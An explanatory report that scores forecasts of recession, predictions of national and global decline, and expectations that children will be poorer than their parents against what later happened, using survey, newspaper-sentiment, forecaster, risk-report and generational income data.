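
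Firms seem to know much of what households know. The survey also asks industrial firms whether they expect to employ more or fewer people over the next three months, and their answers predict unemployment three months later in 23 of the 29 countries. When Blanchflower and Bryson added these answers and a more recent unemployment figure to the forecast, the effect of a 10-point rise in household fear shrank from about 0.3 percentage points to less than 0.1. Household answers were still useful, but less so to a forecaster who already had the other two.

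Blanchflower and Bryson also present what they call out-of-sample predictions, which track unemployment closely through both the financial crisis and the pandemic. They estimated their model on 1,000 random subsamples of the same data, so unlike an ordinary forecast, the model for 2008 could draw on other observations from 2008 and later. It also contains a separate adjustment for each year, which nobody could have known until the year was under way. The close fit shows that the model describes the past well, but it doesn't show that a central bank using it "would have spotted" the crisis many months earlier, as they suggest.

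Hutter and Weber (2015), cited by Blanchflower and Bryson, ran a better test in Germany. They found that the expectations of the heads of regional employment agencies substantially improved forecasts of unemployment one to six months ahead. Consumers' fears helped less, perhaps because the survey question covers the full year ahead. During the financial crisis, even the agency heads became less accurate because they were too pessimistic.

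Fear of unemployment rose in 17 of 28 European countries between 2018 and 2019. In *Wellbeing, Expectations and Unemployment in Europe* (2023), Blanchflower and Bryson likewise find that several kinds of expectations began to decline months before downturns, including the one that came with COVID-19. They think a recession may have been coming even without the pandemic. The pandemic made that impossible to check, and the rise in fear could equally have been a false alarm that seemed correct only because an unrelated disaster caused a downturn.

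Households' fear of unemployment jumped in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in January 2023 Blanchflower and Bryson warned that unemployment would rise much more than central banks expected. Forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank expected the euro area rate to rise from 6.8% to 7.1% in 2023. It fell slightly instead, so the warning based on households' fears was less accurate than the professional forecasts.

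### What newspapers add

Newspapers offer a much longer record than surveys. In *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment* (2023), van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues used 200 million pages from 13,000 local American newspapers to measure economic mood over 170 years. A typical year has about 1,400 papers. Nobody could read so much, so they automated the work:

1. A program called Word2vec gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar numbers. The researchers used this to find terms related to "economy", such as "inflation" and "consumer spending".
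2. They chose a few plainly positive words, such as "boom" and "profit", and a few plainly negative ones, such as "bankruptcy" and "layoff". Other words then received a score according to how closely their use resembled that of each group.
3. For every page with economic news, they compared its language with this dictionary to calculate how positive or negative it was.
4. They averaged the pages into national and state indexes and removed seasonal patterns.
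5. Finally, they removed the part of the index that moved with the tone of news about other subjects.

The method makes some odd mistakes, such as rating "apprehensive" among the most positive words and "solvent" among the most negative. These errors matter less when the index averages over millions of pages, and its correlation with the Michigan index since 1978 has been 0.71.

Between 1850 and 2017, a rise of one standard deviation in news sentiment, a fairly ordinary swing, was followed by about two percentage points more growth in GDP per person over the next year. The relationship is weaker in recent data. In results van Binsbergen and colleagues presented in 2024, the figure was 1.1 points for 1981 to 2017. The estimate for 1850 to 1914 was larger, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

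News sentiment also helps to predict what professional forecasters will say next quarter, so some information appears in newspapers before economists include it in their forecasts. Nearly all of this predictive power comes from pages that discuss the future rather than current events. The index predicts employment and consumer spending but not business investment or industrial production, which suggests that local papers reflect jobs and shopping better than corporate decisions.

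News sentiment improves existing forecasts only slightly. For 1969 to 2019, a model with past growth, interest rates and professional forecasts explained 23% of the variation in quarterly growth. Adding the latest change in news sentiment raised this to 25%, and adding five quarters of changes raised it to 27%. Zhang (2024), who discussed the paper at a conference, pointed out that the professional forecasts had added 11 percentage points, and questioned whether the newspapers' contribution was large enough to matter.

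News has become steadily gloomier in every American state since the 1970s, even though the country's output per person more than doubled over that period. The overall tone of the news would therefore have been a misleading forecast of long-run economic performance. News about other subjects has also become gloomier, so the trend reflects a change in how newspapers write more than a change in the economy.

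Van Binsbergen and colleagues found useful information only because they removed this general gloom and looked at changes from one period to the next. A newspaper that is always bleak can still be informative when it is bleaker than usual, and the same may be true of a public that is always pessimistic.

The reason for the change in tone is less clear. Zhang suggested slower long-term growth or stiffer competition for readers. Slower growth does not easily explain why non-economic news has also become gloomier. Competition is also a doubtful explanation, because many local papers have closed in the past two decades, which should have left the survivors with fewer local rivals.

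The 170-year results come from models fitted to the whole period, so they are not an out-of-sample test. Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020) ran such a test in *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, using 22.5 million Dow Jones Newswires articles to forecast American growth with only the information available at each date. The news contained information that a large standard collection of economic data did not, especially about consumer spending. Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2024) studied 26 newspapers from five European countries in *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* and found that the tone of economic news helped predict GDP growth up to a year ahead, even after allowing for official data and surveys of consumers and businesses.

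News about unemployment and inflation was most useful for forecasting growth in Germany, and news about monetary policy was most useful in Spain and Italy. These differences make it harder to turn the findings into a simple warning like the 10-point rule. The studies all forecast growth as a continuous number, so they don't measure how often bad news came before a recession or how often it was a false alarm.

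### Economists rarely warn in time

Unlike gloomy households, professional forecasters predict too few recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, collected the average private-sector forecast for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which GDP fell, and found 153 of them among 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12%. In April of the year before, the average forecast showed falling GDP for only five of the 153.

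Their counts make it possible to calculate how informative the forecasts were at each stage:

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of recession after a warning | Chance without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 4.7 | 38% | 11% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 5.9 | 44% | 11% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 23 | 76% | 6% |
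| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 27 | 78% | 3% |

Economists rarely warn of a recession early, but when they do, one is roughly three times as likely as usual. Their early forecasts of growth provide almost no reassurance. When the April forecast for the following year showed growth, the chance of a recession was 11.4%, compared with 11.7% overall. Even in October of the recession year itself, economists still expected growth in 35 of the 153 cases.

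In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was for growth of about 3%, which was almost six percentage points too high. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund were no better, with six recessions foreseen and 14 false alarms at the same stage. The consensus record improved somewhat after the financial crisis, when all five of its early successes came. It had given no early warning of any of the 70 previous recessions.

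An and colleagues consider two explanations. Forecasters might lack the information to see recessions coming, or they might see the danger but prefer not to predict it, because a wrong forecast of recession would hurt their reputation more than a correct one would help. An and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because forecasters also underestimate booms and revise those forecasts in a similarly slow way, even though predicting good times would do little harm to their reputation.

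American forecasters look better in one survey, mainly because their forecasts are for the near future. Since 1968, economists in this quarterly survey, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, have estimated the probability that GDP will fall in the next quarter. In *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* (2024), John Rekenthaler of the investment research company Morningstar counted ten warnings, one for each time the average estimate rose above 30%. Eight matched recessions, but most of those eight came after the recession had begun. The average was only 17.9% in August 1990, a month after a recession began, and reached 41.5% in November.

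The 30% threshold was Rekenthaler's own choice. A 20% threshold would have given earlier warnings of the 1980 and 2007 recessions, but also several more false alarms.

### The missing recession of 2023

Rekenthaler's two false alarms were in 1988 and 2022. In 2022, inflation was high, central banks were raising interest rates quickly and many economists expected a recession in 2023, but the American economy grew in every quarter of that year and unemployment stayed below 4%. Even the Federal Reserve, which Blanchflower and Bryson criticised as too optimistic, had projected that unemployment would rise to 4.6%.

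In November 2022 the Bank of England forecast a British recession lasting eight quarters, with unemployment rising from 3.5% to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2025. Output fell slightly in late 2023, but for only two quarters.

The failed warning in 2022 does not make economists' warnings worthless. Even if economists are about five times as likely to warn of a recession when one is coming as when one isn't, most of their early warnings will be false alarms. Households were also gloomy in 2022, but their agreement added little evidence because both groups were reacting to the same inflation and interest rates.

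The table below brings together the records, which are not perfectly comparable. For example, the American recession of 2001 would not count under the definition that An and colleagues use, because GDP rose for the year as a whole. The economists made their forecasts before the event, but Rekenthaler chose his threshold afterwards.

| Warning | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Out of sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
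| US households, 10-point rule, 1978–2020 | 5 (6 by the authors' count) | 1 | Not counted | No |
| US households, 10-point rule, 2021–2026 | 0 | 0 | 2, and 1 warning still open | Yes |
| European households, fear of unemployment, 1985–2022 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | No |
| European households, warning of January 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| US local newspapers, 1850–2017 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | No |
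| Economists in 63 countries, April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 | Yes |
| Economists in 63 countries, October of the same year | 118 | 35 | 33 | Yes |
| US economists, next-quarter survey since 1968 | 8, mostly late | 0 | 2 | Partly |

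## Predictions of national and global decline by scholars and leaders

People who predict a country's decline tend to think in decades and seldom specify what will fall, by how much or by when. This makes their predictions harder to check than economists' recession forecasts, which usually name a year. Anyone scoring predictions of decline has to choose the measures and judge absolute and relative decline separately.

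### Five waves of American declinism

Each of the five waves that Huntington counted in 1988 had a recognisable trigger. The American Interest's *Same Old Songs* (2009), by the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, describes them in turn:

1. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans feared that they were falling behind in both technology and economic growth.
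2. In the late 1960s the Vietnam War seemed to be wearing the country out while Western Europe and East Asia grew stronger.
3. In 1973 an oil embargo raised fears of slow growth and high inflation for years to come.
4. In 1979 the Iranian revolution pushed up oil prices again, and the Soviet Union, after a long military build-up, invaded Afghanistan.
5. In 1987 the stock market crashed. The United States had large budget and trade deficits, and Japan seemed about to overtake it.

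Other writers divide the same history differently, so the number of false alarms depends partly on who counts them. According to The National Interest's *The Myth of America's Triumph*, the German journalist Josef Joffe treats Vietnam and the oil shocks as one wave of alarm and adds two later ones, about China and a broken American economy.

The most influential of these predictions came in the late 1980s. Paul Kennedy, a historian at Yale, argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that leading countries tend to weaken themselves by taking on too many military commitments. A country takes on commitments around the world as it grows rich, and keeps them when other economies start to grow faster. Paying for them uses money that could have gone into productive investment, so growth slows further and the country can afford even less power than before. Kennedy called this "imperial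 overstretch" and thought the United States was following Britain into it.

According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Kennedy predicted that American power would decline relative to that of others whatever anyone did. He thought leaders could manage this decline prudently, or deny it and speed it up.

Huntington divided the declinists' case into three claims: that the United States was losing ground economically, that economic strength determines other kinds of power, and that military spending was the main cause of the decline. He disputed the first and scorned the third. Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026), an essay on the debate, recounts his reasons. He thought the American share of world output and exports had held steady since the 1960s. Defence took well under 10% of American output even at the height of Reagan's build-up. Consumption took 78%, compared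 with 67% in Japan, so if the country was investing too little, high consumption was a more likely cause than military spending.

Many Americans agreed with Kennedy anyway. Joel Kotkin, in The American Interest (2007), cites polls from the end of the 1980s in which four in ten expected things to get worse over the next five years, twice as many as in 1984. During George H. W. Bush's presidency, three in five thought the country was in decline.

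### How the American predictions turned out

Most of these predictions can be checked against three measures: the American share of world output, income per head in the rival country compared with the American level, and what eventually happened to the rival. The figures below are rounded from the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, which adjust for price differences between countries. The Soviet figures after 1991 cover the states that replaced the Soviet Union.

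| | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of world output | 24% | 22% | 21% | 21% | 22% | 19% |
| Soviet income per head (US = 100) | 35 | 37 | 35 | 30 | 16 | 25 |
| Japanese income per head (US = 100) | 35 | 65 | 72 | 81 | 73 | 73 |

The Sputnik scare was wrong about the Soviet Union, whose income level stayed at little more than a third of the American level for the next twenty years. American income per head rose by about a third in the 1960s alone. The worry had some basis, since Phenomenal World notes that American industrial output fell between mid-1953 and mid-1958. But much of the alarm rested on false information. Some experts believed the Soviet Union had thousands of long-range missiles, roughly a hundred times the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimate, which was itself too high. The American share of world output did fall in the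 two decades after Sputnik, but the countries whose share grew were mostly allies.

The pessimists of the Vietnam years were more accurate. President Richard Nixon spoke of "five great power centres in the world" and compared the United States with Greece and Rome on the edge of decadence, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Not dead yet*. He was partly right about economic power, since Japan's income per head rose from 65% of the American level in 1970 to 81% in 1990. But he was wrong about military power, because twenty years after his speech there was one superpower, and neither Western Europe nor Japan had become an independent military rival.

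The fears of 1973 were largely correct about the economy for about a decade. American income per head grew by about 13% in the ten years after the embargo, down from more than a third in the ten years before, and inflation remained a serious problem into the early 1980s. This was slower growth rather than absolute decline, and because growth also slowed in Western Europe and Japan, the American share of world output hardly changed.

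The pessimism of 1979 about American power was the clearest failure, since the Soviet Union no longer existed twelve years later. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Structure, Strategy, and American Power* (2016) describes how bad that year looked, with inflation and stagnation at home and repeated humiliations abroad.

Japan's supposed victory was almost as short-lived. According to Kotkin, the economist Lawrence Krause told Congress in 1986 that "Japan is replacing America as the world's strongest economic power". Japanese share prices began to collapse in 1990, and over the next ten years income per head grew by about 10% in Japan and 23% in the United States. Phenomenal World credits Huntington with noticing in 1988 that the Japanese model was already producing diminishing returns.

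Kennedy's own forecast is harder to score. Ten years after his book, the American share of world output was slightly higher, so he seemed to be wrong. After twenty years it was about two percentage points lower, but mainly because of the growth of China, which had barely featured in the American debate of the 1980s. His theory also fits some of the evidence that people use against him. Defence spending fell from about 6% of American output in the mid-1980s to about 3% in 2000, and growth picked up, as the theory would predict for a country that cut back in time. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union collapsed under its military burden, and Friedberg remarks that it was the superpower suffering from overstretch. Kennedy had described Soviet problems at length, but he did not think the country was close to collapse.

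None of the five waves was followed by absolute decline within twenty years, or by the named rival overtaking the United States. More important, if each warning is given ten years to come true, the five cover nearly every year from 1957 to 1997. Like a recession forecast repeated every year, the warnings therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a new wave was almost no evidence of whether decline was near.

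Huntington's other explanation was that fear of decline prompted Americans to prevent it. If he was right, the warnings were self-defeating rather than mistaken, and the score above is too harsh.

### Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union

British pessimists have a better record. Books such as Michael Shanks's *The Stagnant Society* (1961) and *Suicide of a Nation?* (1963), a collection edited by Arthur Koestler, argued that Britain was falling behind its neighbours. In 1960, on Maddison's figures, British income per head was slightly above West Germany's and about 15% above France's. By 1980 it was well below both. Yet British income per head had risen by about 50% since 1960. Shanks and Koestler's contributors were right about relative decline, but readers who expected the country to become poor were wrong. By 2000 Britain had roughly caught up with France again.

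Rudyard Kipling's pessimism about British power proved right. In 1897, during the celebrations of Queen Victoria's sixty years on the throne, he imagined in his poem *Recessional* that the empire would fall as Nineveh and Tyre had. Joffe writes in The American Interest that Kipling was only a generation early. Germany and the United States were already growing faster than Britain, and the empire was almost entirely gone by the late 1960s. British incomes were much higher by then, so losing the largest empire in history did not bring an absolute decline in living standards.

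The best-known French warning of decline this century is Nicolas Baverez's *La France qui tombe* ("France is falling"), a bestseller in 2003. French output per head rose by a little over a tenth after inflation between then and 2019, so France did not decline in absolute terms. But German output per head rose by about a quarter, and France went from clearly above the European Union's average to roughly level with it by 2024. Baverez was right about relative decline. However, commentators at the time were calling Germany "the sick man of Europe", so a forecaster who relied on the general mood would have had trouble telling which of the two countries would fall behind.

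Japan before 1990 is a case of confidence shortly before a decline, though much of the confidence was foreign. The Harvard sociologist Ezra Vogel published *Japan as Number One* in 1979, and in 1992, two years after Japan's stock market crashed, the American presidential candidate Paul Tsongas was still telling voters that Japan had won the Cold War. Gloom became widespread among the Japanese only after growth slowed, so it was mainly a reaction to the slowdown. It was reasonably accurate about relative decline, since income per head fell from 81% of the American level in 1990 to 73% in 2000 and stayed there, but the Japanese continued to get slightly richer in absolute terms.

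Only the Soviet Union suffered an absolute decline on a large scale. Income per head in its territory fell by more than 40% between 1990 and 1998. A few writers had predicted the collapse. Andrei Amalrik, a dissident, published the essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1970, and the French demographer Emmanuel Todd predicted the end of the Soviet system in 1976, partly because infant mortality was rising. Amalrik's date was seven years early, and he expected the regime to fall because of a war with China that never happened. Todd's evidence was better, because rising infant mortality in a modern state is a sign of trouble even when official figures show growth.

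Most experts did not foresee the end of the Cold War. Kotkin writes that it surprised universities, the press and the intelligence services, and that in the 1980s the economist John Kenneth Galbraith still expected the Soviet and Western systems to converge.

| Prediction | Absolute decline? | Relative decline? |
|---|---|---|
| US overtaken by the Soviet Union (1957, 1979) | No | Not against the Soviet Union |
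| US reduced to one power among several (late 1960s) | No | Economically in part, militarily no |
| US facing years of slow growth (1973) | No, but growth slowed sharply | Very little |
| US overtaken by Japan (1987) | No | Not against Japan, but against China after 2000 |
| Britain falling behind its neighbours (early 1960s) | No | Yes, until about 1980 |
| France falling (2003) | No | Yes |
| Japan becoming number one (1979–1992) | No, but growth almost stopped | Yes, so the optimists were wrong |
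| Soviet Union collapsing (1970, 1976) | Yes | Yes |

These cases suggest that declinists are much more often right about relative decline than about absolute decline. This is partly because relative decline is common among leading countries, which lose ground by definition whenever poorer ones catch up. The list also favours the pessimists, since people remember Amalrik and Todd because they were right, and nobody has counted the writers who predicted the collapse of states that still exist.

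### Confidence before a fall

Official confidence can be as misleading as gloom. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme that promised to overtake American output per head by 1970. In 1970, Soviet income per head was 37% of the American level.

Americans talked unusually little about decline in the late 1990s. Phenomenal World quotes the economist Rudi Dornbusch, who said in 1998, "This expansion will run forever." It ended in March 2001. Other economists speculated about a future without government debt. The essay treats this calm as a failure of the usual warnings. Productivity growth later slowed, and American manufacturing output, which had more than doubled between 1975 and 2000, was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2000. If this counts as decline, the optimists of 1998 failed to predict it, after forty years of false alarms from pessimists.

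Opinion among foreign policy experts has been even less stable. In February 2002, after the quick defeat of the Taliban in Afghanistan, Kennedy himself wrote of American supremacy, "Nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power". By the spring of 2003, Friedberg recalls, writers on the left and right were discussing an American empire. By the end of 2006, with Iraq in chaos, even Charles Krauthammer, who had announced the "unipolar moment" in 1990, thought that American power had peaked. The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range forecasts for the US government, said in 2004 that the United States would remain the most powerful actor in the world economically, technologically and militarily, but in 2008 it predicted relative decline.

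These judgements changed much more than the American economy or armed forces did. Friedberg thinks that many of the experts confused having resources with being able to get results, first overestimating what the army could achieve in Iraq and then treating the failure there as a sign of general weakness.

### Can anyone test a prediction of decline?

Joffe argues that predictions of American decline are political programmes disguised as measurement. He compares declinists to biblical prophets, who predict ruin to make people repent and offer rescue to those who do. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and Joffe says Ronald Reagan did much the same twenty years later. In Joffe's view, these predictions survive their failures because they "invariably come without a due date", or with one that keeps moving.

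Joffe's best example shows that he overstates this. Paul Samuelson, whose textbook was used by generations of economics students, suggested around the time of Sputnik that Soviet national income might pass the American level by 1984 and would certainly do so by 1997. In the 1980 edition he postponed the dates, the later one to 2012. Changing them did not reflect well on Samuelson, but giving dates made his forecast testable, and it failed. In 1984 the Soviet economy was roughly two-fifths the size of the American one.

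Goldman Sachs later made a similar forecast about China, but moved the date earlier instead of later. In 2003 the bank's economists expected China's economy to overtake America's by about 2040, and in 2009 they changed this to 2027. At market exchange rates, China's economy was only about two-thirds the size of America's in 2025, so the 2027 forecast will almost certainly be wrong. Adjusted for price differences, however, China's economy overtook America's in the mid-2010s.

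Joffe's own evidence also depends on the choice of measure. Writing in the early 2010s, he said that the American share of world output had held steady for forty years. At market exchange rates this still looks right, since the share was about a quarter in both 1980 and 2024. Adjusted for price differences between countries, it fell from about 21% to 15% over the same period. Market exchange rates are better for measuring what a country can buy abroad, including oil, foreign companies and the goodwill of allies, while price-adjusted figures are better for comparing how much each country produces.

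Joffe also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 82,000 predictions from 284 experts over twenty years and found that most of them did worse than random guessing. This is a strong reason not to trust confident experts, but Tetlock's experts predicted progress and stability as well as decline. Joffe's own view that American decline is "not likely" has no date either.

He concedes the main objection to his case, which is that predictions of American decline could still come true even though past ones have failed. Rome, the Ottoman Empire and the Soviet Union all declined beyond recovery. Friedberg made the same point in 2009 and added that the conditions that had let the United States recover after the Cold War might no longer exist.

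A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the failures should count. Suppose someone begins with no idea how often such warnings come true. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, puts the chance that the next warning is right at

(past successes + 1) ÷ (past warnings + 2)

With no successes in five waves of warnings, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 7 chance, or 14%, that the next will prove right. The failures are a good reason for doubt, but a risk of that size is still large enough for a government to take seriously. The five waves also overlapped and concerned a single country, so they provide less evidence than five independent tests would. Evidence about present conditions could easily outweigh them.

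The meaning of decline can also change from one warning to the next. El-Din (2003), in *Huntington's Shift to the Declinist Camp*, argues that Huntington himself became a declinist after the Cold War, and that his real concern was moral decay rather than relative power. Huntington's earlier rebuttal was about shares of world output, so it does not apply to moral decay.

### The American debate in 2026

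An essay in *Phenomenal World* makes a serious case that this time is different. Huntington believed that the United States would keep renewing itself because its politics were open and its economy was competitive. The essay argues that both conditions are now in doubt, citing the repression of protesters and migrants, a decade of erratic protectionism, and trouble at companies that once embodied American industrial strength, such as Boeing and Intel. Views on the right have also changed. In May 2026 the conservative writer Christopher Caldwell argued in the *New York Times* for managing American decline, much as Kennedy recommended in the 1980s.

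The evidence about manufacturing is the most persuasive because it shows an absolute fall over 25 years and doesn't depend on what happens in China. But manufacturing is a small part of the American economy, and total output per head rose by more than a third over the same period. Boeing and Intel are weaker evidence. In the late 1980s, declinists also pointed to failing American companies, mostly makers of cars and consumer electronics, but the next successful firms appeared in computing and software.

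Americans have also doubted their institutions before. The wave of 1973 coincided with the Watergate scandal, and in 1979, as Kotkin recalls, President Jimmy Carter spoke of "a crisis of confidence". The political argument is hard to test. According to the essay, the United States might deteriorate without limit and still remain the strongest country in the world, so almost any future short of complete collapse is compatible with the argument. A testable version would include a specific prediction, for example that American manufacturing output will still be below its 2000 level in 2036, or that American income per head will grow more slowly than Western Europe's over the decade to 2036.

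### The World Economic Forum's risk rankings

The World Economic Forum, which brings business and political leaders together in Davos each January, has published an annual report on global risks since 2006. For the *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and civil society rated the severity of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten. According to its preface, the report "does not offer predictions".

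However, respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey did have to make a prediction. They chose the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and 18% picked geoeconomic confrontation, meaning states' use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against each other. The Forum has also taken credit for successful predictions. In its *How have global risks evolved?* (2015), Catherine Bolgar, a writer for the Forum's partner Zurich Insurance, wrote that the report was never meant as a crystal ball, but a few paragraphs later she called its experts' consensus an "uncanny canary in the coalmine".

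The three largest global shocks of the period give that description a fair test:

| Shock | Report | Leading concerns | Where the shock ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2008 | January 2007 | Asset prices, oil prices, failure of information systems | Collapse of asset prices in the top five for both likelihood and impact |
| Pandemic, 2020 | January 2020 | Economic and political confrontation in the short term, climate in the long term | Infectious disease tenth for impact |
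| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | January 2022 | Extreme weather, livelihoods, failure to act on climate change | War between states outside the top ten for the next two years |

The 2007 report's experts rightly put a collapse in asset prices near the top of both lists more than a year before the worst of the financial crisis, although American house prices had already begun to slip. They were also right about oil, which rose from $60 a barrel in early 2007 to $145 in July 2008. But they gave similar prominence to a sharp slowdown in China, which remained a leading risk until 2010 and never came on the scale they feared.

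The 2020 report appeared in mid-January, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in China. According to the World Economic Forum's summary (2020), its experts were most worried in the short term about geoeconomic and political pressures. The five risks they considered most likely over ten years were all environmental. Within weeks, with Wuhan under lockdown, Power Magazine pointed out that the report had ranked infectious disease only tenth for impact. Two years later the experts did no better at anticipating the war in Ukraine. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) confirms that extreme weather led the two-year list in 2022. Geoeconomic confrontation appeared only on the ten-year list, in ninth place.

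A place in the top ten is weak evidence of foresight, because someone picking ten of the current 33 risks at random would include any given one 30% of the time. *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases*, a study of the reports from 2006 to 2024, finds that for most types of risk, their likelihood ratings consistently failed to match the shocks that occurred.

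The rankings often follow the latest crisis. Pandemics were fourth for impact in 2007, soon after a scare about avian influenza. Infectious disease had dropped to tenth by January 2020, then rose to first a year later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The cost of living led the two-year list in 2023, after the inflation of 2022. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) ranked armed conflict between states first among the risks for the coming year, up from eighth, and the Forum acknowledged that respondents could hardly avoid thinking about the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan. Geoeconomic confrontation climbed eight places to lead the two-year list in 2026, after a year of tariff disputes.

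The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* for 2025 reviewed twenty years of the Forum's surveys and found the same pattern for asset bubbles, which ranked high during the financial crisis and just after it, then fell sharply as the economy recovered. The review is less convincing about armed conflict, whose ten-year ranking rose from 24th to 7th between 2010 and 2011. The Forum suggests that the Syrian civil war, which began in March 2011, may have been partly responsible. But the reports come out in January, so if those years refer to editions, the experts became worried before the war started.

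Environmental risks are the main exception. Extreme weather has been among the top six ten-year risks since 2014, whatever else was in the news, and its inflation-adjusted cost per event has risen by nearly 77% over five decades. Short-term concern still shifts, however. In 2026 most environmental risks fell in the two-year ranking, and respondents rated every environmental risk less severe than the year before, although the climate had not improved.

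Reacting to current events can help experts predict war. Wars tend to last, so an expert who ranks war highly because one is under way will often be right about the following year. Current events are much less useful for predicting pandemics and financial crises, which usually come after long quiet periods in which experts have turned their attention to other risks.

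## Whether children will be poorer than their parents

Unlike most predictions of national decline, the forecast that today's children will be poorer than their parents is one researchers can check, by comparing the incomes of the two generations at the same age. Pollsters have also asked about it in similar words for decades.

### What people in 36 countries expect

In spring 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 36 countries whether children in their country would grow up to be financially better or worse off than their parents. Across the countries, a median of 57% said "worse off" and 34% said "better off" (Wike, Fagan and colleagues, 2025, *Economic Inequality Seen as Major Challenge Around the World*). The table shows the five most and five least pessimistic countries.

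| | Worse off, 2024 | Better off, 2024 | Worse off, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 81% | 14% | 90% |
| Italy | 79% | 19% | 73% |
| United Kingdom | 79% | 19% | 74% |
| Australia | 79% | 20% | 53% |
| Canada | 78% | 16% | 64% |
| Israel | 26% | 48% | 27% |
| Philippines | 26% | 70% | 29% |
| Indonesia | 22% | 71% | 25% |
| Bangladesh | 20% | 73% | 19% (2014) |
| India | 19% | 75% | 23% (winter 2013–14) |

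Japan (77%), Spain (75%) and the United States (74%) were not far behind Canada. People in richer countries were generally gloomier. A median of 26% in high-income countries expected children to be better off, compared with 44% in middle-income countries.

Pessimism was higher than before the pandemic in 15 of the 31 countries with earlier figures. In Germany it rose from 42% in 2019 to 61% in 2024, and in South Korea from 37% in 2013 to 66%. Changes in method may explain part of some increases. Pew moved its Italian survey from face-to-face to telephone interviews in 2020, and its Australian survey has since moved online. In Poland, pessimism fell from 61% in 2013 to 25% in 2018, and had risen only to 31% by 2024.

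Politics affects the answers too. In Hungary, 20% of the governing party's supporters expected children to be worse off, compared with 57% of everyone else.

It is too early to check these forecasts, because a child who was ten in 2013 will not turn 36 until 2039. But some American polls are old enough that the children in question have grown up.

### Older American polls

In January 1983, the Roper Organization asked Americans how likely it was that young people would have a better life than their parents, and 54% thought it likely, according to Gallup, which later took over the question. A *Newsweek* poll of August 1994 came closer to Pew's wording by asking whether most children would grow up to be better or worse off than their parents. *Once Again, the Future Ain't What It Used to Be* (Taylor, Funk and Craighill, 2006) reports that 33% said better off and 50% said worse off. A child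 who was ten then was about 36 in 2020, so researchers can now check the forecast.

People were more hopeful about their own children. In the same 1994 poll, 47% of parents expected their children to be better off and 39% expected them to be worse off. Winship (2010), in *Do Americans Think Their Kids Will Do Better?*, calls this pattern the "I'm OK, They're Not" syndrome, a name he takes from the journalist David Whitman. The IGC, an institute at Florida State University, found that Americans are still more sceptical about the nation's children than about their own (IGC, 2026).

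The national answers also change too fast to be good forecasts of a generation's income, which changes slowly. In polls listed by PollingReport, the share of people who felt confident that life would be better for their children's generation fell from 41% in December 1992 to 25% nine months later, and was back up to 49% in December 2001. On the Roper question, 71% were optimistic in 1999 and 44% in April 2011. Those two polls were partly about the same people, since an American born in 1996 was three during the first and fifteen during the second. Their prospects may have worsened after the financial crisis, but probably not by as much as the mood did.

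Winship found that parents' hopes mostly followed the business cycle, much like the short-term expectations in the Michigan survey, and had not declined over the long run. In both 1939 and 1990, 61% thought their children's opportunities would be better than their own, although unemployment was about three times as high in 1939.

His data end in 2010, and opinion about the nation's children has since become gloomier. Gallup reported that optimism on the Roper question fell by 18 points between June 2019 and September 2022, to 42%. In November 2023 only 19% of voters felt confident about their children's generation, a record low, according to The Week's *Where is the American dream now?*

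As with consumer sentiment, the answers also depend on who is president. Mendes reports in *In U.S., Optimism About Future for Youth Reaches All-Time Low* that in 2011, under a Democratic president, 60% of Democrats and fewer than a third of Republicans were optimistic. In 2008, under a Republican president, Republicans were the more optimistic party.

### What happened to incomes

*Has Generational Progress Stalled?* (Corinth and Larrimore, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how these children fared. It uses a large government survey covering 1963 to 2023 to compare generations at ages 36 to 40. Its main measure is household income after taxes, adjusted for inflation and household size. This includes cash benefits and help with food and rent, but not health insurance. The table shows how much higher each generation's median income was than the previous generation's.

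| Generation | Born | After taxes and benefits | Before taxes and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Generation | 1928–1945 | 36% | 45% |
| Baby Boomers | 1946–1964 | 26% | 31% |
| Generation X | 1965–1980 | 16% | 10% |
| Millennials | 1981–1996 | 20% | 15% |

Many Millennials have Baby Boomer parents, so comparing the two generations means combining the two most recent gains. The typical Millennial household had an income 39% higher than the typical Boomer household at the same age (1.16 × 1.20 = 1.39). With a price index that shows more inflation, the gain is about 26%. On either measure, the half of Americans who in 1994 expected children to be worse off were wrong about typical incomes.

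Poorer Millennials gained too. Income at the 25th percentile, the level that a quarter of people fall below, was 21% higher for Millennials than for Generation X. Only the oldest Millennials had reached their late thirties by 2023, and incomes tend to rise over time, so the generation's final figures may be higher.

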